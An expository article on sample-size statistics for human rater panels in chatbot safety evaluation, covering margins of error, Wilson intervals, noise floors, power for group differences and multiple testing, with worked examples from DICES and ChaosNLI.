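# How many raters are needed to estimate what different groups prefer

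## What a rater panel is meant to estimate

Companies that build chatbots, and researchers who test them, rely on people to judge what the chatbots produce. Each person, called a rater, marks a reply as safe or unsafe, or picks the better of two replies. The reply or pair of replies being judged is called an item. The raters, together with whatever the study records about their age, sex, race or country, form a panel.

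Raters often disagree. If everyone in a population judged the same item, a certain share would give each possible answer, and those shares are the item's response distribution for that population. A subgroup, such as women or people over sixty, has its own response distribution. Researchers can't ask everyone, so they ask a panel and use its shares as an estimate. The number of raters they need depends on which shares they want to estimate and how much error they can accept.

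### One conversation, 104 raters

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes Google's Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety (DICES) collection, for which 123 people in the United States each judged the same 350 chatbot conversations. The researchers dropped 19 raters for poor work, which left 104: 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Each rater answered 16 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply in each conversation. The rater's overall verdict was "unsafe" if any answer was "yes, this is a problem", "unsure" if there was no "yes" but at least one "unsure", and "safe" otherwise.

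*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) highlights one of these conversations, in which a person proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the person returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Most datasets would record only the majority label, "unsafe".

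Seventy percent of the Black raters (16 of 23) chose "unsafe", compared with 36% of the White raters (9 of 25), so most of the White raters did not choose the majority label. Among the other 56 raters, the share was 64%. Answers differed less by age and gender: 67% of those in Generation X or older chose "unsafe", compared with 55% of Generation Z, and 61% of women did, compared with 55% of men. Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racist violence have made Black Americans more alert to talk of lynching. That is plausible, but the groups of Black and White raters are small, so their percentages have wide margins of error.

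A majority label also hides how close the vote was. A comment that 51% of people find toxic gets the same label as one that 95% find toxic, a loss that Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, illustrate with a similar pair. Keeping the full split for the whole panel solves only that part of the problem. The share for a population is a weighted average of the shares in its subgroups,

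$$p_i = \sum_g w_g \, p_{ig},$$

where $p_{ig}$ is the share of group $g$ that gives a certain answer to item $i$, and $w_g$ is the group's share of the population. Very different groups can produce the same average. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a made-up case with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. An AI model that predicts 20% and 80%, exactly the wrong way round, still gets the overall figure of 50% right. Its total variation distance from the human answers (half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions) is zero for the population and 0.6 within each group.

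### Four different targets

"How many raters?" has no single answer partly because people ask it about four different quantities.

The most basic quantity to estimate is one group's distribution of answers on one item, the $p_{ig}$ of the formula. An example is the share of Black American adults who would call the lynching-tree conversation unsafe. Only that group's responses to that item measure it directly. DICES has 23 such responses, and its 349 other conversations help only if the analyst assumes that people's answers to one conversation are informative about their answers to another.

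Developers often care more about a group's average rating over many conversations than about its rating of any one conversation. For example, they may want to know how often Black raters find a chatbot's replies unsafe. Each conversation then needs only a few responses, because chance errors tend to cancel out across conversations. But adding conversations does not average out a rater's general tendency to be strict, because it affects all of that rater's responses.

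The goal may instead be to estimate the difference between two groups, on one item or on average. In the example, the difference is 34 percentage points. Both groups' shares have chance error, and both errors affect the difference, so it is always less certain than the more precisely estimated share. A panel large enough to describe each group reasonably well can still be too small to establish that they differ.

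The remaining target is which of two AI models comes closer to human ratings. Researchers who make this comparison don't need a precise estimate of any group's share, as long as the better model reliably comes out ahead. Rough human data is enough when the models are far apart, but even good data may not settle the question when they are nearly tied. Much of the recent literature with "how many raters" in its titles is about this comparison, including Korn and Welty's article and the study behind it, Pandita, Korn and colleagues' *Forest vs Tree* (2025). Their much-quoted budget of around 1,000 ratings in total is for telling two models apart, not for estimating, for example, what Latine women think of a given reply.

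### Three ways for the estimate to be wrong

Suppose the target is fixed and every rater is careful. The estimate can still miss.

Chance determines who ends up on the panel. Another 23 Black raters recruited in the same way would have split 16 to 7 on the lynching-tree conversation only by coincidence. Using more raters reduces the error that comes from this chance variation.

Chance also decides which items the raters see. Across all 350 DICES conversations, just over 60% of verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure", and a different 350 would have moved those figures somewhat. Only more items reduce this error, and it does not arise at all when the target is a single conversation. (The DICES items also have a bias that no number of them would cure, if the aim were to describe everyday use: people wrote them to provoke the chatbot into something unsafe.)

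A panel may also differ from the population in its makeup. The DICES researchers wanted to compare groups, so they aimed for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age and race. This design works well for comparing groups but poorly for estimating a national figure. Suppose a population is 70% White, 10% Black and 20% everyone else. Applying the shares from the example gives 0.70 × 36% + 0.10 × 70% + 0.20 × 64% = 45%. "Unsafe" falls from 59% to 45% and is no longer the majority answer, although only the group proportions have changed. Adding ten thousand raters in the DICES proportions would not have corrected the 59%. Reweighting can correct an imbalance that the researcher knows about, such as race, but it can't show whether the paid contractors who rated for DICES think like other people of their own age and race.

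Resampling can simulate both kinds of chance. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) draws items at random from an existing collection, allowing repeats, then draws raters in the same way and rebuilds the dataset from the draws. It does this 1,000 times to see how much the result varies. According to *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024), nearly all evaluations account for variation between items but ignore variation between the responses to an item. Even resampling both items and raters can't detect an unrepresentative panel, because every redraw comes from the same people.

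A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate, calculated so that if researchers repeated the study many times with fresh raters, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true share. The margin of error is half the width of that range, so "60%, give or take 10 points" means an interval from 50% to 70%. The usual interval for a share accounts only for chance in the choice of raters. If the panel is unrepresentative, the interval can be very narrow and still miss the true share.

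When a study aims to detect a difference, its power is the probability that it will detect a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Researchers calculate power before they collect data, and commonly aim for 80%. A study with 50% power to detect a 20-point gap between two groups will miss such a gap half the time, so its failure to find one is very weak evidence that the groups agree. Researchers use significance tests and confidence intervals to guard against the opposite mistake of reporting a difference that chance produced.

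### Careless answers and sincere ones

Some ratings don't reflect the rater's opinion. A rater who marked the lynching-tree conversation "safe" may have thought it over and seen no danger, or may have missed the reference, misread the instructions or clicked through to get paid, and the recorded answer is the same in every case. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) lists five sources of problems in labels (error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the annotator) and points out that problems that look alike in the results often need different fixes.

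Carelessness does more than add fuzz. Suppose a fraction $c$ of raters pick one of two answers at random, and a share $p$ of the rest choose "unsafe". The expected result is

$$(1-c)\,p + \frac{c}{2}.$$

With $p$ at 90% and a fifth of the raters careless, the expected result is 82%. If a second group has the same opinion but no careless raters, the study will find a false gap of 8 points. If a fifth of the raters in each group are careless, the study will instead understate any real gap by a fifth. A bigger panel does not help, since it only measures the 82% more precisely.

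The usual defense is to remove bad raters, so the criteria for identifying them matter. The DICES team looked for people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label, which seems reasonable. Homan and Serapio-García's group also flagged raters who disagreed with the others unusually often, then checked their answers by hand before excluding anyone. That criterion is awkward in a study of what minorities think because, without the manual check, it would remove the disagreement the study is meant to find. Aroyo and colleagues concede that they cannot yet properly separate sincere disagreement from noise.

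Asking the same people twice helps separate stable disagreement from inconsistency. In a test-retest check, raters judge some of the same items again after a delay, without being told their earlier answers. Raters who were guessing are more likely to change their answers than raters with a settled view. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) includes such a check on numerical judgments of unclear pictures, five months after the first round. Raters' second scores had a rank correlation of 0.788 with their own first scores, compared with about 0.67 between different raters. If these figures are read loosely as shares of variance, roughly two-thirds of the difference between two raters would also appear between one rater's first and second scores, and only the remaining third would be stable disagreement.

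*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found a different pattern in another task. Raters scored how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, and later scored some pairs again in reverse order. No repeat score differed from the original by more than one point, but agreement between raters was modest. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, ranged from 0.33 for similarity of meaning to 0.61 for similarity of form. The raters seem to be consistent individually but to differ in how they judge similarity, although staying within one point is a lenient test of consistency on a five-point scale.

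Retesting takes time and money, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) cites an old warning that repetition can make people careless, distracted or lax. Retesting also measures consistency, not correctness, so a rater who misunderstood the question the first time may misunderstand it the same way again. Asking raters for their reasons can help expose such misunderstandings. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labeled 500 items, explained each label, and later reviewed their own explanations and one another's. Many apparent differences of opinion turned out to be mistakes. But an average of 1.50 different labels per item remained after the annotators reviewed their own work, and 1.28 remained after peer review. Peers may reject a view because they do not share it, so 1.50 is probably the fairer measure of real differences of opinion.

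### Where "three to five labels" came from

Most annotation projects collect three to five ratings per item. *Forest vs Tree* traces this practice to *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008), which examined whether untrained workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, could replace expensive experts in labeling text for machine learning.

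Snow and colleagues collected ten labels per item on five tasks. In one task, workers scored 100 news headlines for six emotions and for overall tone, giving 7,000 ratings for a total of two dollars. They averaged the scores of two workers, then three, and so on up to ten, and checked how closely each average tracked the experts' scores. On average, four workers did as well as one expert, which is the study's famous result. The number needed varied a lot by emotion. Two workers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, surprise took nine, and ten were not enough for fear. In a separate experiment, Snow and colleagues trained a simple program to recognize the emotions. On five of the seven scales, the program did better when trained on a single set of workers' labels than on one expert's labels.

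These are good answers to how many amateurs can replace an expert, but they all measure quality by closeness to the experts. Averaging helps by that measure because it cancels individual raters' differences. Anyone estimating a response distribution needs to measure those differences, both between raters and between groups of raters. There is also no obvious expert to match. In DICES, the safety specialist's label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of the conversations, and in most of those cases the specialist chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe".

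With four labels, the measured share of raters who chose an answer can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Even the majority label is unreliable with so few raters. Among random draws of five people from the 104 who judged the lynching-tree conversation, "unsafe" would get at least three of the five votes in about 66% of draws, and 28% of draws would include no Black rater.

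## Raters per item and the precision of one distribution

Take one item, one population and two possible answers. A share $p$ of the population would call a certain chatbot reply unsafe, and a researcher picks $K$ people at random and asks each of them once. If "unsafe" counts as 1 and "safe" as 0, one person's answer has a mean of $p$ and a variance of $p(1-p)$. Averaging $K$ independent answers divides the variance by $K$. The panel's share, $\hat p$, therefore has a standard error (its typical distance from $p$ over repeated panels) of

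$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}.$$

Unless the panel is small, $\hat p$ roughly follows a normal curve, and 95% of a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its center. This gives the margin of error $d$ and, turned round, the number of raters for a chosen margin:

$$d = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}, \qquad K = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}.$$

The product $p(1-p)$ is largest when $p$ is 50%, so 50% is the safe assumption when the share is unknown. A margin of 10 points then takes 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.1² = 96.04, which rounds up to 97 raters. A margin of 5 points takes 385, because halving the margin quadruples the panel. *Should Medical Assistance in Dying Be Extended to Incompetent Patients With Dementia?*, the protocol for a survey of four groups in Quebec, has a target of 385 respondents per group for this reason. A researcher who expects a share near 30% needs only 323 for the same 5-point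 margin. That example comes from *Evaluation of Sampling Requirements to Answer Management Questions* (Brenden, 2013), which was written for fishery managers studying the origins of Lake Michigan's salmon, but the same formula applies to raters.

| Raters per item (K) | Margin at a 50% share | Margin at 20% or 80% | Margin at 10% or 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±43.8 points | ±35.1 | ±26.3 |
| 10 | ±31.0 | ±24.8 | ±18.6 |
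| 25 | ±19.6 | ±15.7 | ±11.8 |
| 50 | ±13.9 | ±11.1 | ±8.3 |
| 100 | ±9.8 | ±7.8 | ±5.9 |
| 400 | ±4.9 | ±3.9 | ±2.9 |

With the customary five labels per item, an estimated share near 50% is consistent with almost any true share. The margins of error apply to each item separately, so a researcher who puts a 95% interval on each of the 350 DICES conversations should expect 17 or 18 of the intervals to miss the true share.

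For rare answers, a margin of error that seems small can be useless. If 4% of people would find a reply dangerous, a margin of 5 points doesn't distinguish that share from zero. Getting within 2 points takes 369 raters. Before using any of these formulas, a researcher has to choose between absolute precision (a fixed number of points) and relative precision (a fixed fraction of the share), a choice Brenden also raises.

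### Intervals for small panels

At the top of the table's last column, the interval extends below zero (10% minus 26.3 points), which is impossible for a share. The method fails worse when none of the five raters chooses "unsafe". Then $\hat p$ and the estimated standard error are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though five raters cannot establish that nobody in the population would object. If the true share is 10%, this happens to 59% of five-person panels, and the textbook interval contains the true share only about 40% of the time.

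Statisticians call this textbook formula the Wald interval. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) reports that, with a sample of 20, a 95% Wald interval contains the true value 85.1% of the time on average. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) advises against the Wald interval for general use.

The trouble is that the Wald interval takes its standard error from $\hat p$, which may itself be far off. In 1927 Edwin Wilson proposed a better way. For each candidate value of $p$, work out what the standard error would be if that value were true, and keep the value if $\hat p$ lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving for the values that survive gives

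$$\frac{K\hat p + z^2/2}{K+z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{K+z^2}\sqrt{K\hat p(1-\hat p)+\frac{z^2}{4}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

The center of this interval is the share the panel would have if it gained $z^2$, or about 3.84, imaginary votes, split evenly between the two answers. With five real raters the imaginary votes carry 43% of the weight, and with 100 they carry less than 4%. When nobody out of five says "unsafe", the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 43%. In the example with a true share of 10%, it succeeds about 92% of the time. The pull towards 50% makes the interval more honest, but it contains no information about the population, so $\hat p$ is still the figure to report as the estimate. (Bayesian models replace the imaginary votes with information from other groups and items.)

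*A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (Kahouadji, 2025) simulated every sample size from 1 to 100 with true shares from 1% to 99%. The Wald interval contained the true share at least 95% of the time in only 14% of these 9,900 combinations, and the Wilson interval in 61%. A simpler method, which adds two votes for each answer and then uses the Wald formula, did best at 75%. This scoring understates how well the Wilson interval performs, because an interval that contains the true share 94.9% of the time counts as a failure, and with 1,000 simulations per combination, chance alone puts many results just below 95%. Either the Wilson interval or the simpler method will do. The "exact" Clopper-Pearson interval never falls below 95%, but it is usually wider than necessary. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) cites advice from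 Brown and colleagues to use the Wilson interval or the Bayesian Jeffreys interval for small samples.

The choice of interval can matter even with 23 raters. Of the 23 Black raters who judged the lynching-tree conversation, 16 called it unsafe. The Wald interval for that share is 51% to 88%, which would establish a majority. The Wilson interval is 49% to 84%, which would not, because it includes 50%.

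### More than two answers

DICES raters choose among three verdicts, and many surveys offer five or more answers. If each answer's share gets its own 95% interval, the chance that at least one interval misses its true share is greater than 5%. Simultaneous intervals are wider, so that all of them contain their true shares in 95% of studies.

*On Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Multinomial Proportions* (Goodman, 1965) does this by dividing the permitted 5% error among the answers and using the resulting larger $z$ in Wilson's formula. With three answers, $z$ rises from 1.96 to 2.39. For the lynching-tree conversation, 61 of the 104 raters answered "unsafe", 35 "safe" and 8 "unsure", which gives intervals of 47% to 69%, 24% to 45% and 3% to 16%. "Unsafe" is very probably the most common answer in a population with this panel's makeup, but even 104 raters are too few to establish that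 more than half would give it.

To plan a study with Goodman's method, a researcher could assume the worst case of 50% for every answer, but this is wasteful because the shares have to add up to 100%. In 1987 the statistician Steven Thompson looked for the least favorable distribution that is actually possible. The bad cases are those in which $m$ answers are equally common and nobody gives any of the others. They require

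$$K = \frac{z_m^2}{d^2}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right),$$

where $z_m$ is the critical value for an error rate of 5% divided by $m$. Apart from the $1/d^2$, this comes to 1.26 for two answers, 1.27 for three, 1.17 for four and 1.06 for five. Three equally common answers are therefore the worst case, however many answers the question has. Adding more answers makes the shares smaller, and small shares have small errors. Brenden reproduces Thompson's table, in which the exact constant is 1.27359. It gives 128 raters for a margin of 10 points on every answer at once, 510 for 5 points and 2,038 for 2.5 points.

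A panel of 97 raters isn't much worse. Pollsters often quote one margin of error, calculated at a 50% share, for every answer in a poll. Fitzpatrick and Scott (1987), in *Quick Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Multinomial Proportions*, proved that if this margin has a small error rate $\alpha$ for one answer, it holds for all the answers at once with a probability of at least $1-2\alpha$. So 99% margins hold for every answer at least 98% of the time. For 95% margins, the worst case is three answers with equal shares, and the guarantee is about 89%.

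If earlier data show roughly how people will answer, the panel can be smaller. *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model* gives a formula, based on Goodman's intervals, that uses each answer's expected share instead of the worst case. The answer that needs the most raters sets the panel size. For an expected split of 90%, 5% and 5%, a margin of 10 points requires 52 raters. When one answer is expected to get about half the votes, the formula gives more than 128 raters, and Thompson's figure is the one to use.

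### How far the whole distribution is off

A researcher comparing a panel with an AI model's predictions usually wants one number for the whole distribution. Shekhar, Javidi and Ghavamzadeh (2019), in *Adaptive Sampling for Estimating Multiple Probability Distributions*, give a bound on the expected sum of absolute errors:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_j \left|\hat p_j - p_j\right| \;\le\; \sum_j \sqrt{\frac{p_j(1-p_j)}{K}}.$$

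The inequality holds because an average absolute error cannot exceed the root of the average squared error, and for each answer that root is the standard error from the start of this calculation. Total variation distance is half the sum on the left. For an item that splits its population 50/50, the bound on that distance is $0.5/\sqrt K$, or 0.22 for five raters and 0.05 for 100. An exact formula, which Shekhar and colleagues credit to Diaconis and Zabell, gives values 16 to 20% lower.

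| Raters per item (K) | Expected distance from the true distribution | Expected distance between two separate panels of K |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 25 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

These are total variation distances for a 50/50 item. With three equally common answers, the expected distance from the truth is larger, at 0.26 for five raters and 0.056 for 100. Near-unanimous items have smaller distances.

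### What small panels do to measures of disagreement

The last column of the table compares two panels drawn from the same population. The true distance is zero, but panels of five differ by 0.25 on average. Each panel's share is right on average, but a distance can't be negative, so errors in either direction increase it instead of canceling. A plug-in estimate, which treats panel shares as if they were population shares, is therefore above zero on average even when two populations are identical. The distance that chance alone produces is called the noise floor.

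Entropy has the opposite bias. Entropy, $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, measures how evenly a population is divided. It is 0 if everyone agrees and, with natural logarithms, 0.693 for a 50/50 split. Five people can't divide evenly between two answers, and the average entropy of five-person panels from a 50/50 population is 0.577, which is 17% too low. For larger panels the shortfall is about $(m-1)/(2K)$, where $m$ is the number of answers in use and $K$ is the number of raters. A dataset with five labels per item will therefore appear to show more agreement than one with 100 labels per item, even if the underlying opinions are the same.

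Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another common measure of the gap between two distributions, can fail completely. The divergence of $p$ from $q$ is

$$\sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

If $q$ comes from a panel in which nobody gave answer $j$, the formula divides by zero and gives an infinite result. An answer that 10% of the population would give is missing from 59% of five-person panels and 7% of 25-person panels. Analysts often replace the zero with a small constant, but the result then depends on the constant they choose. If the other distribution puts 10% on the missing answer, a constant of 0.001 adds 0.46 to the divergence and a constant of 0.000001 adds 1.15.

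Researchers can estimate the noise floor from the panel they already have:

1. Shuffle the $K$ raters of an item and split them into two halves.
2. Calculate the distance between the halves, with the same measure that the study uses.
3. Repeat with many shuffles and average the results, then average over items.

The average distance between random halves of a panel of $K$ raters is the floor for two panels of $K/2$. For total variation distance, dividing it by $\sqrt 2$ gives the approximate floor for two panels of $K$, and dividing it by 2 gives the expected distance between the full panel and the true distribution. That distance is also the expected score of an AI model that predicts the true distribution perfectly. Random halves of the 104 raters of the lynching-tree conversation differ by about 0.10 on average, so the full panel is probably about 0.05 from the population it represents.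 A model that scores 0.05 on this item may have no room to improve.

Squared differences are easier to correct. On average, sampling noise adds the sum of the two panels' variances to $\sum_j(\hat p_j-\hat q_j)^2$, and $\sum_j \hat p_j(1-\hat p_j)/(K-1)$ estimates one panel's variance without bias. Subtracting this estimate for each panel gives an unbiased estimate of the true squared distance. The result can be negative for a single item, so it is best averaged over many items.

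### What 100 labels per item show

The best-known test of these ideas is ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) introduced it in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. For items taken from the older datasets SNLI and MNLI, workers read a text and decided whether a second statement was definitely true, definitely false or neither. For the remaining items, from αNLI, they chose which of two events better explained how a short story ended.

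For 200 items from each part, Nie and colleagues collected another 100 labels per item from entirely different workers. They compared the two panels by Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. The average distance was 0.042 for αNLI, 0.061 for the SNLI part and 0.070 for the MNLI part. Chance alone would produce about 0.04 to 0.05 with two possible answers and 0.06 to 0.08 with three, depending on the base of the logarithm. So nearly all of the difference between the panels looks like sampling noise, which suggests that a new panel would disagree in much the same way.

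Nie and colleagues present these distances as an estimate of human performance for AI models to match. But both panels contain noise and a model's prediction need not, so a perfect model would score about 0.03 to 0.05 against one panel of 100, better than the second human panel did. Averaging over 1,500 items makes a model's score steadier but doesn't remove this remaining distance. Researchers still use the dataset as a standard. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) uses it in work on aligning language models, and *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) treats the 100 labels as an estimate of the true distribution. Treating them this way is reasonable as long as the differences being studied are much larger than 0.03 to 0.05. The models of 2020 scored far above that range, between 0.21 and 0.32.

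KL divergence behaved less well. It was about 0.04 between the two human panels in all three parts, two to four times what a large-sample approximation predicts, probably because rare answers inflate it. The models' results show this sensitivity more clearly. On αNLI, the smaller BERT model and a coin flip were equally far from the human answers by Jensen–Shannon distance (0.32), but the model's KL divergence was 3.80 and the coin flip's was 0.41. The likely cause is the model's overconfidence, because KL divergence rises sharply when a model gives almost no probability to an answer people chose.

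A model can also score better without producing a more human-like distribution. Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Capturing Label Distribution*, roughly halved a model's KL divergence on ChaosNLI by making all its predictions less confident, without changing which answer it ranked first. The resulting predictions sometimes gave high probability to both "definitely true" and "definitely false", which is rare among people. Zhang and colleagues also report the average entropy of the human labels, 0.563 for the SNLI part and 0.732 for the MNLI part. With 100 labels, the entropy estimate is expected to be only about 0.01 too low, so panels of this size measure entropy well.

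### Finding the majority

Identifying the most common answer is a different problem, and the number of raters it takes depends almost entirely on how close the vote is. If 80% of a population would say "unsafe", five raters will produce the correct majority 94% of the time and seven will do so 97% of the time. If 55% would, five raters are right only 59% of the time. For close votes and an odd number of raters, the number needed for 95% reliability is approximately

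$$K \approx \frac{1.645^2\,p(1-p)}{(p-0.5)^2},$$

with 1.645 in place of 1.96 because only an error in one direction changes the winner. At 55% this gives about 270 raters, and at 51% about 6,800.

The number of raters needed to estimate the shares depends much less on how evenly opinion is split than the number needed to identify the majority. A margin of error of 10 points takes 62 raters at 80/20 and 96 at 55/45. Seven raters can identify the majority at 80/20, but their estimate of its size has a margin of error of about 30 points. At 55/45, 96 raters can show that opinion is roughly evenly divided, which for many purposes is more useful than knowing which side is slightly ahead.

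ChaosNLI shows how unstable close majorities are. The two panels of 100 agreed on the majority label for 97% of αNLI items, 94% of SNLI items and 86% of MNLI items. The original SNLI and MNLI labels came from only five people per item, and the new majority differed from the old one on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. Nie and colleagues chose items on which only three of the original five had agreed, so those rates are not typical. The overturned labels make up 4% of the full SNLI development set and 5% of the MNLI one, each of which contains about 10,000 items.

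One of them concerns a woman wearing headphones and sitting on a bench. Three of the original five workers thought it definitely true that she was listening to music, but 93 of the later 100 thought it uncertain. If 7% of people think it definitely true, at least three of five will do so about 3 times in 1,000. Among 10,000 items, chance alone could produce a few such cases. The two groups may also have understood "definitely" differently.

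## Raters per subgroup and the detection of group differences

A large panel may include very few people from the group a researcher wants to study. Unless the analyst uses a model to borrow information from other groups (pooling), the group's margin of error comes from the single-population formula with $K_g$, the number of the group's members who judged the item, in place of $K$. With the 23 Black raters in DICES, the margin at a 50% share is about 20 points, and adding 900 White raters would not change it.

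The total number of raters in a dataset is therefore a poor guide to its precision. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) examines eight safety datasets that record both demographics and country. One, PRISM, has about 1,300 raters, but each judged only their own chatbot conversations, so every item has a single rating. Another, D3, has more than 4,300 raters of social media comments, but the design required only three ratings per comment from each of eight world regions. If all three raters from a region find a comment offensive, the Wilson interval for the share of that region's raters who would find it offensive runs from 44% to 100%.

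### The number of raters needed to find a gap

Suppose $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true shares of two groups that would call an item unsafe, and each group supplies $K_g$ raters. The variances of independent estimates add, so the standard error of the difference is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{K_g}}.$$

By the usual standard, a difference is significant if it exceeds $1.96\,s$. If the true gap $\delta$ were exactly that large, half of all studies would miss it. For 80% of studies to find it, the true gap must be another $0.84\,s$ larger, because 80% of a normal curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its center. So $\delta$ must be $2.80\,s$, which gives

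$$K_g = \frac{7.85\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{\delta^2}.$$

| True shares in the two groups | Gap | Raters per group, 80% power | Raters per group, 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 70% | 40 points | 21 | 28 |
| 35% and 65% | 30 | 40 | 54 |
| 40% and 60% | 20 | 95 | 127 |
| 45% and 55% | 10 | 389 | 521 |
| 10% and 20% | 10 | 197 | 263 |
| 47.5% and 52.5% | 5 | 1,566 | 2,097 |

These numbers are for one item and one pair of groups. Fisher's exact test, a more cautious choice for small samples, needs about 7 more raters per group for a 30-point gap and 10 more for a 20-point gap. Estimating a gap to within 10 points takes 193 raters per group, compared with 97 raters to estimate one group's share to within 10 points.

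With about 24 Black and 24 White raters, DICES has 80% power to detect a gap between the two groups on a single conversation only if the gap is 37 points or more. It would miss a 20-point gap about 70% of the time.

Five ratings per item are too few to establish any gap between two groups. As Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) point out in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, the most even split of five raters between two groups is 3 to 2. The most extreme result would be all three raters from one group saying "unsafe" and both from the other saying "safe". If group membership made no difference, this pattern would still occur one time in ten, so even this result is not significant at the 5% level.

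### The lynching-tree conversation again

Nine of 25 White raters called the lynching-tree conversation unsafe, which gives a Wilson interval of 20% to 55%. The overlap with the interval for Black raters (49% to 84%) does not mean the gap could easily be zero, because both estimates would have to be wrong in opposite directions. The gap is 34 points, with a standard error of 13.6 and an interval of 7 to 60 points. (Combining the two Wilson intervals gives 5 to 55.) The groups probably differ, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. Measuring it to within 10 points would take about 170 raters per group.

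Even that conclusion assumes that someone picked the conversation before seeing the ratings. Homan and colleagues had 1,340 conversations, of which this panel judged 350, and they used this one as an illustration. People tend to choose illustrations with striking gaps. If Black and White Americans had identical opinions and every conversation split both groups evenly, about 7 of 350 conversations would still show a gap of at least 34 points with groups of this size, and the largest gap would typically be around 45. With 1,340 conversations, about 27 would show a gap that large, and the largest would be around 50. Most of the real conversations divided people less evenly, so the figures for them would be somewhat lower.

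Selection exaggerates real gaps too. If the true gap is 15 points and each group has 25 raters, about 19% of panels will show a significant difference, and the average gap in those panels will be 35 points. The subject of the lynching-tree conversation makes a real difference plausible, but the true gap is probably smaller than 34 points. A researcher can avoid the problem by choosing items for their content before looking at the ratings, or by using half of the raters' responses to choose items and the other half to measure the gap.

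### Testing many items and groups

The five racial groups in DICES form ten pairs. Comparing every pair on all 350 conversations takes 3,500 tests, and if no groups differed, about 175 tests would be significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, which makes even one false finding unlikely. A gap would then need a p-value (the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the groups agreed) below 0.000014, and few real gaps would meet that threshold.

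Researchers who can tolerate a few false findings often instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those they report. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$-th with a limit of $0.05\,k/m$. It accepts every result up to the last one whose p-value is within its limit. If ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.030 and 0.041, and four above 0.05, the first four limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so the first four results are accepted. The fifth p-value exceeds its limit of 0.025, and the later ones exceed theirs too. The researcher would report six results without correction and two with Bonferroni.

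Suppose 50 of 350 items have a real 20-point gap between two groups and the other 300 have none.

- With 95 raters per group and no correction, the researcher will find about 40 of the real gaps and 15 false ones.
- With 24 raters per group and no correction, there will be about 15 real findings and 15 false ones.
- With 95 raters per group and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, there will be about 22 real findings and one false one.
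- To find 40 of the 50 real gaps with the correction, the researcher needs about 155 raters per group.

With 24 raters per group, the corrected test would find almost nothing. The lynching-tree gap has a p-value of about 0.02, so among 350 comparisons of Black and White raters it would pass only if at least 140 had p-values that small. (The standard guarantee also assumes that the tests are independent or positively related, which is not certain when the same raters judge every item.)

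Saakyan and colleagues looked for items that divide cultures. They grouped countries into four quadrants by their values and called an item culturally sensitive if raters in exactly one quadrant would probably find it unsafe. In most of the datasets, about 10% of items met this definition, and about 3% did under a stricter threshold. But they included quadrants with as few as three ratings. If two quadrants have three raters each, and opinion in both is evenly divided, the rule flags the item 22% of the time. Such false flags are less likely for the many items that had more raters or clearer majorities, but some of the 10% must be noise.

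Resampling the same ratings many times does not add information. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) introduced DIVE, a set of 1,000 AI-generated images with ratings from 637 people. In each of 100 rounds, they drew five ratings per image from one group and five from everyone else, and they kept the images that only one side flagged in at least half of the rounds. The South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 images for bias that the other raters did not. But each image had only about six ratings from each ethnic group, so the rounds kept reusing the same few people.

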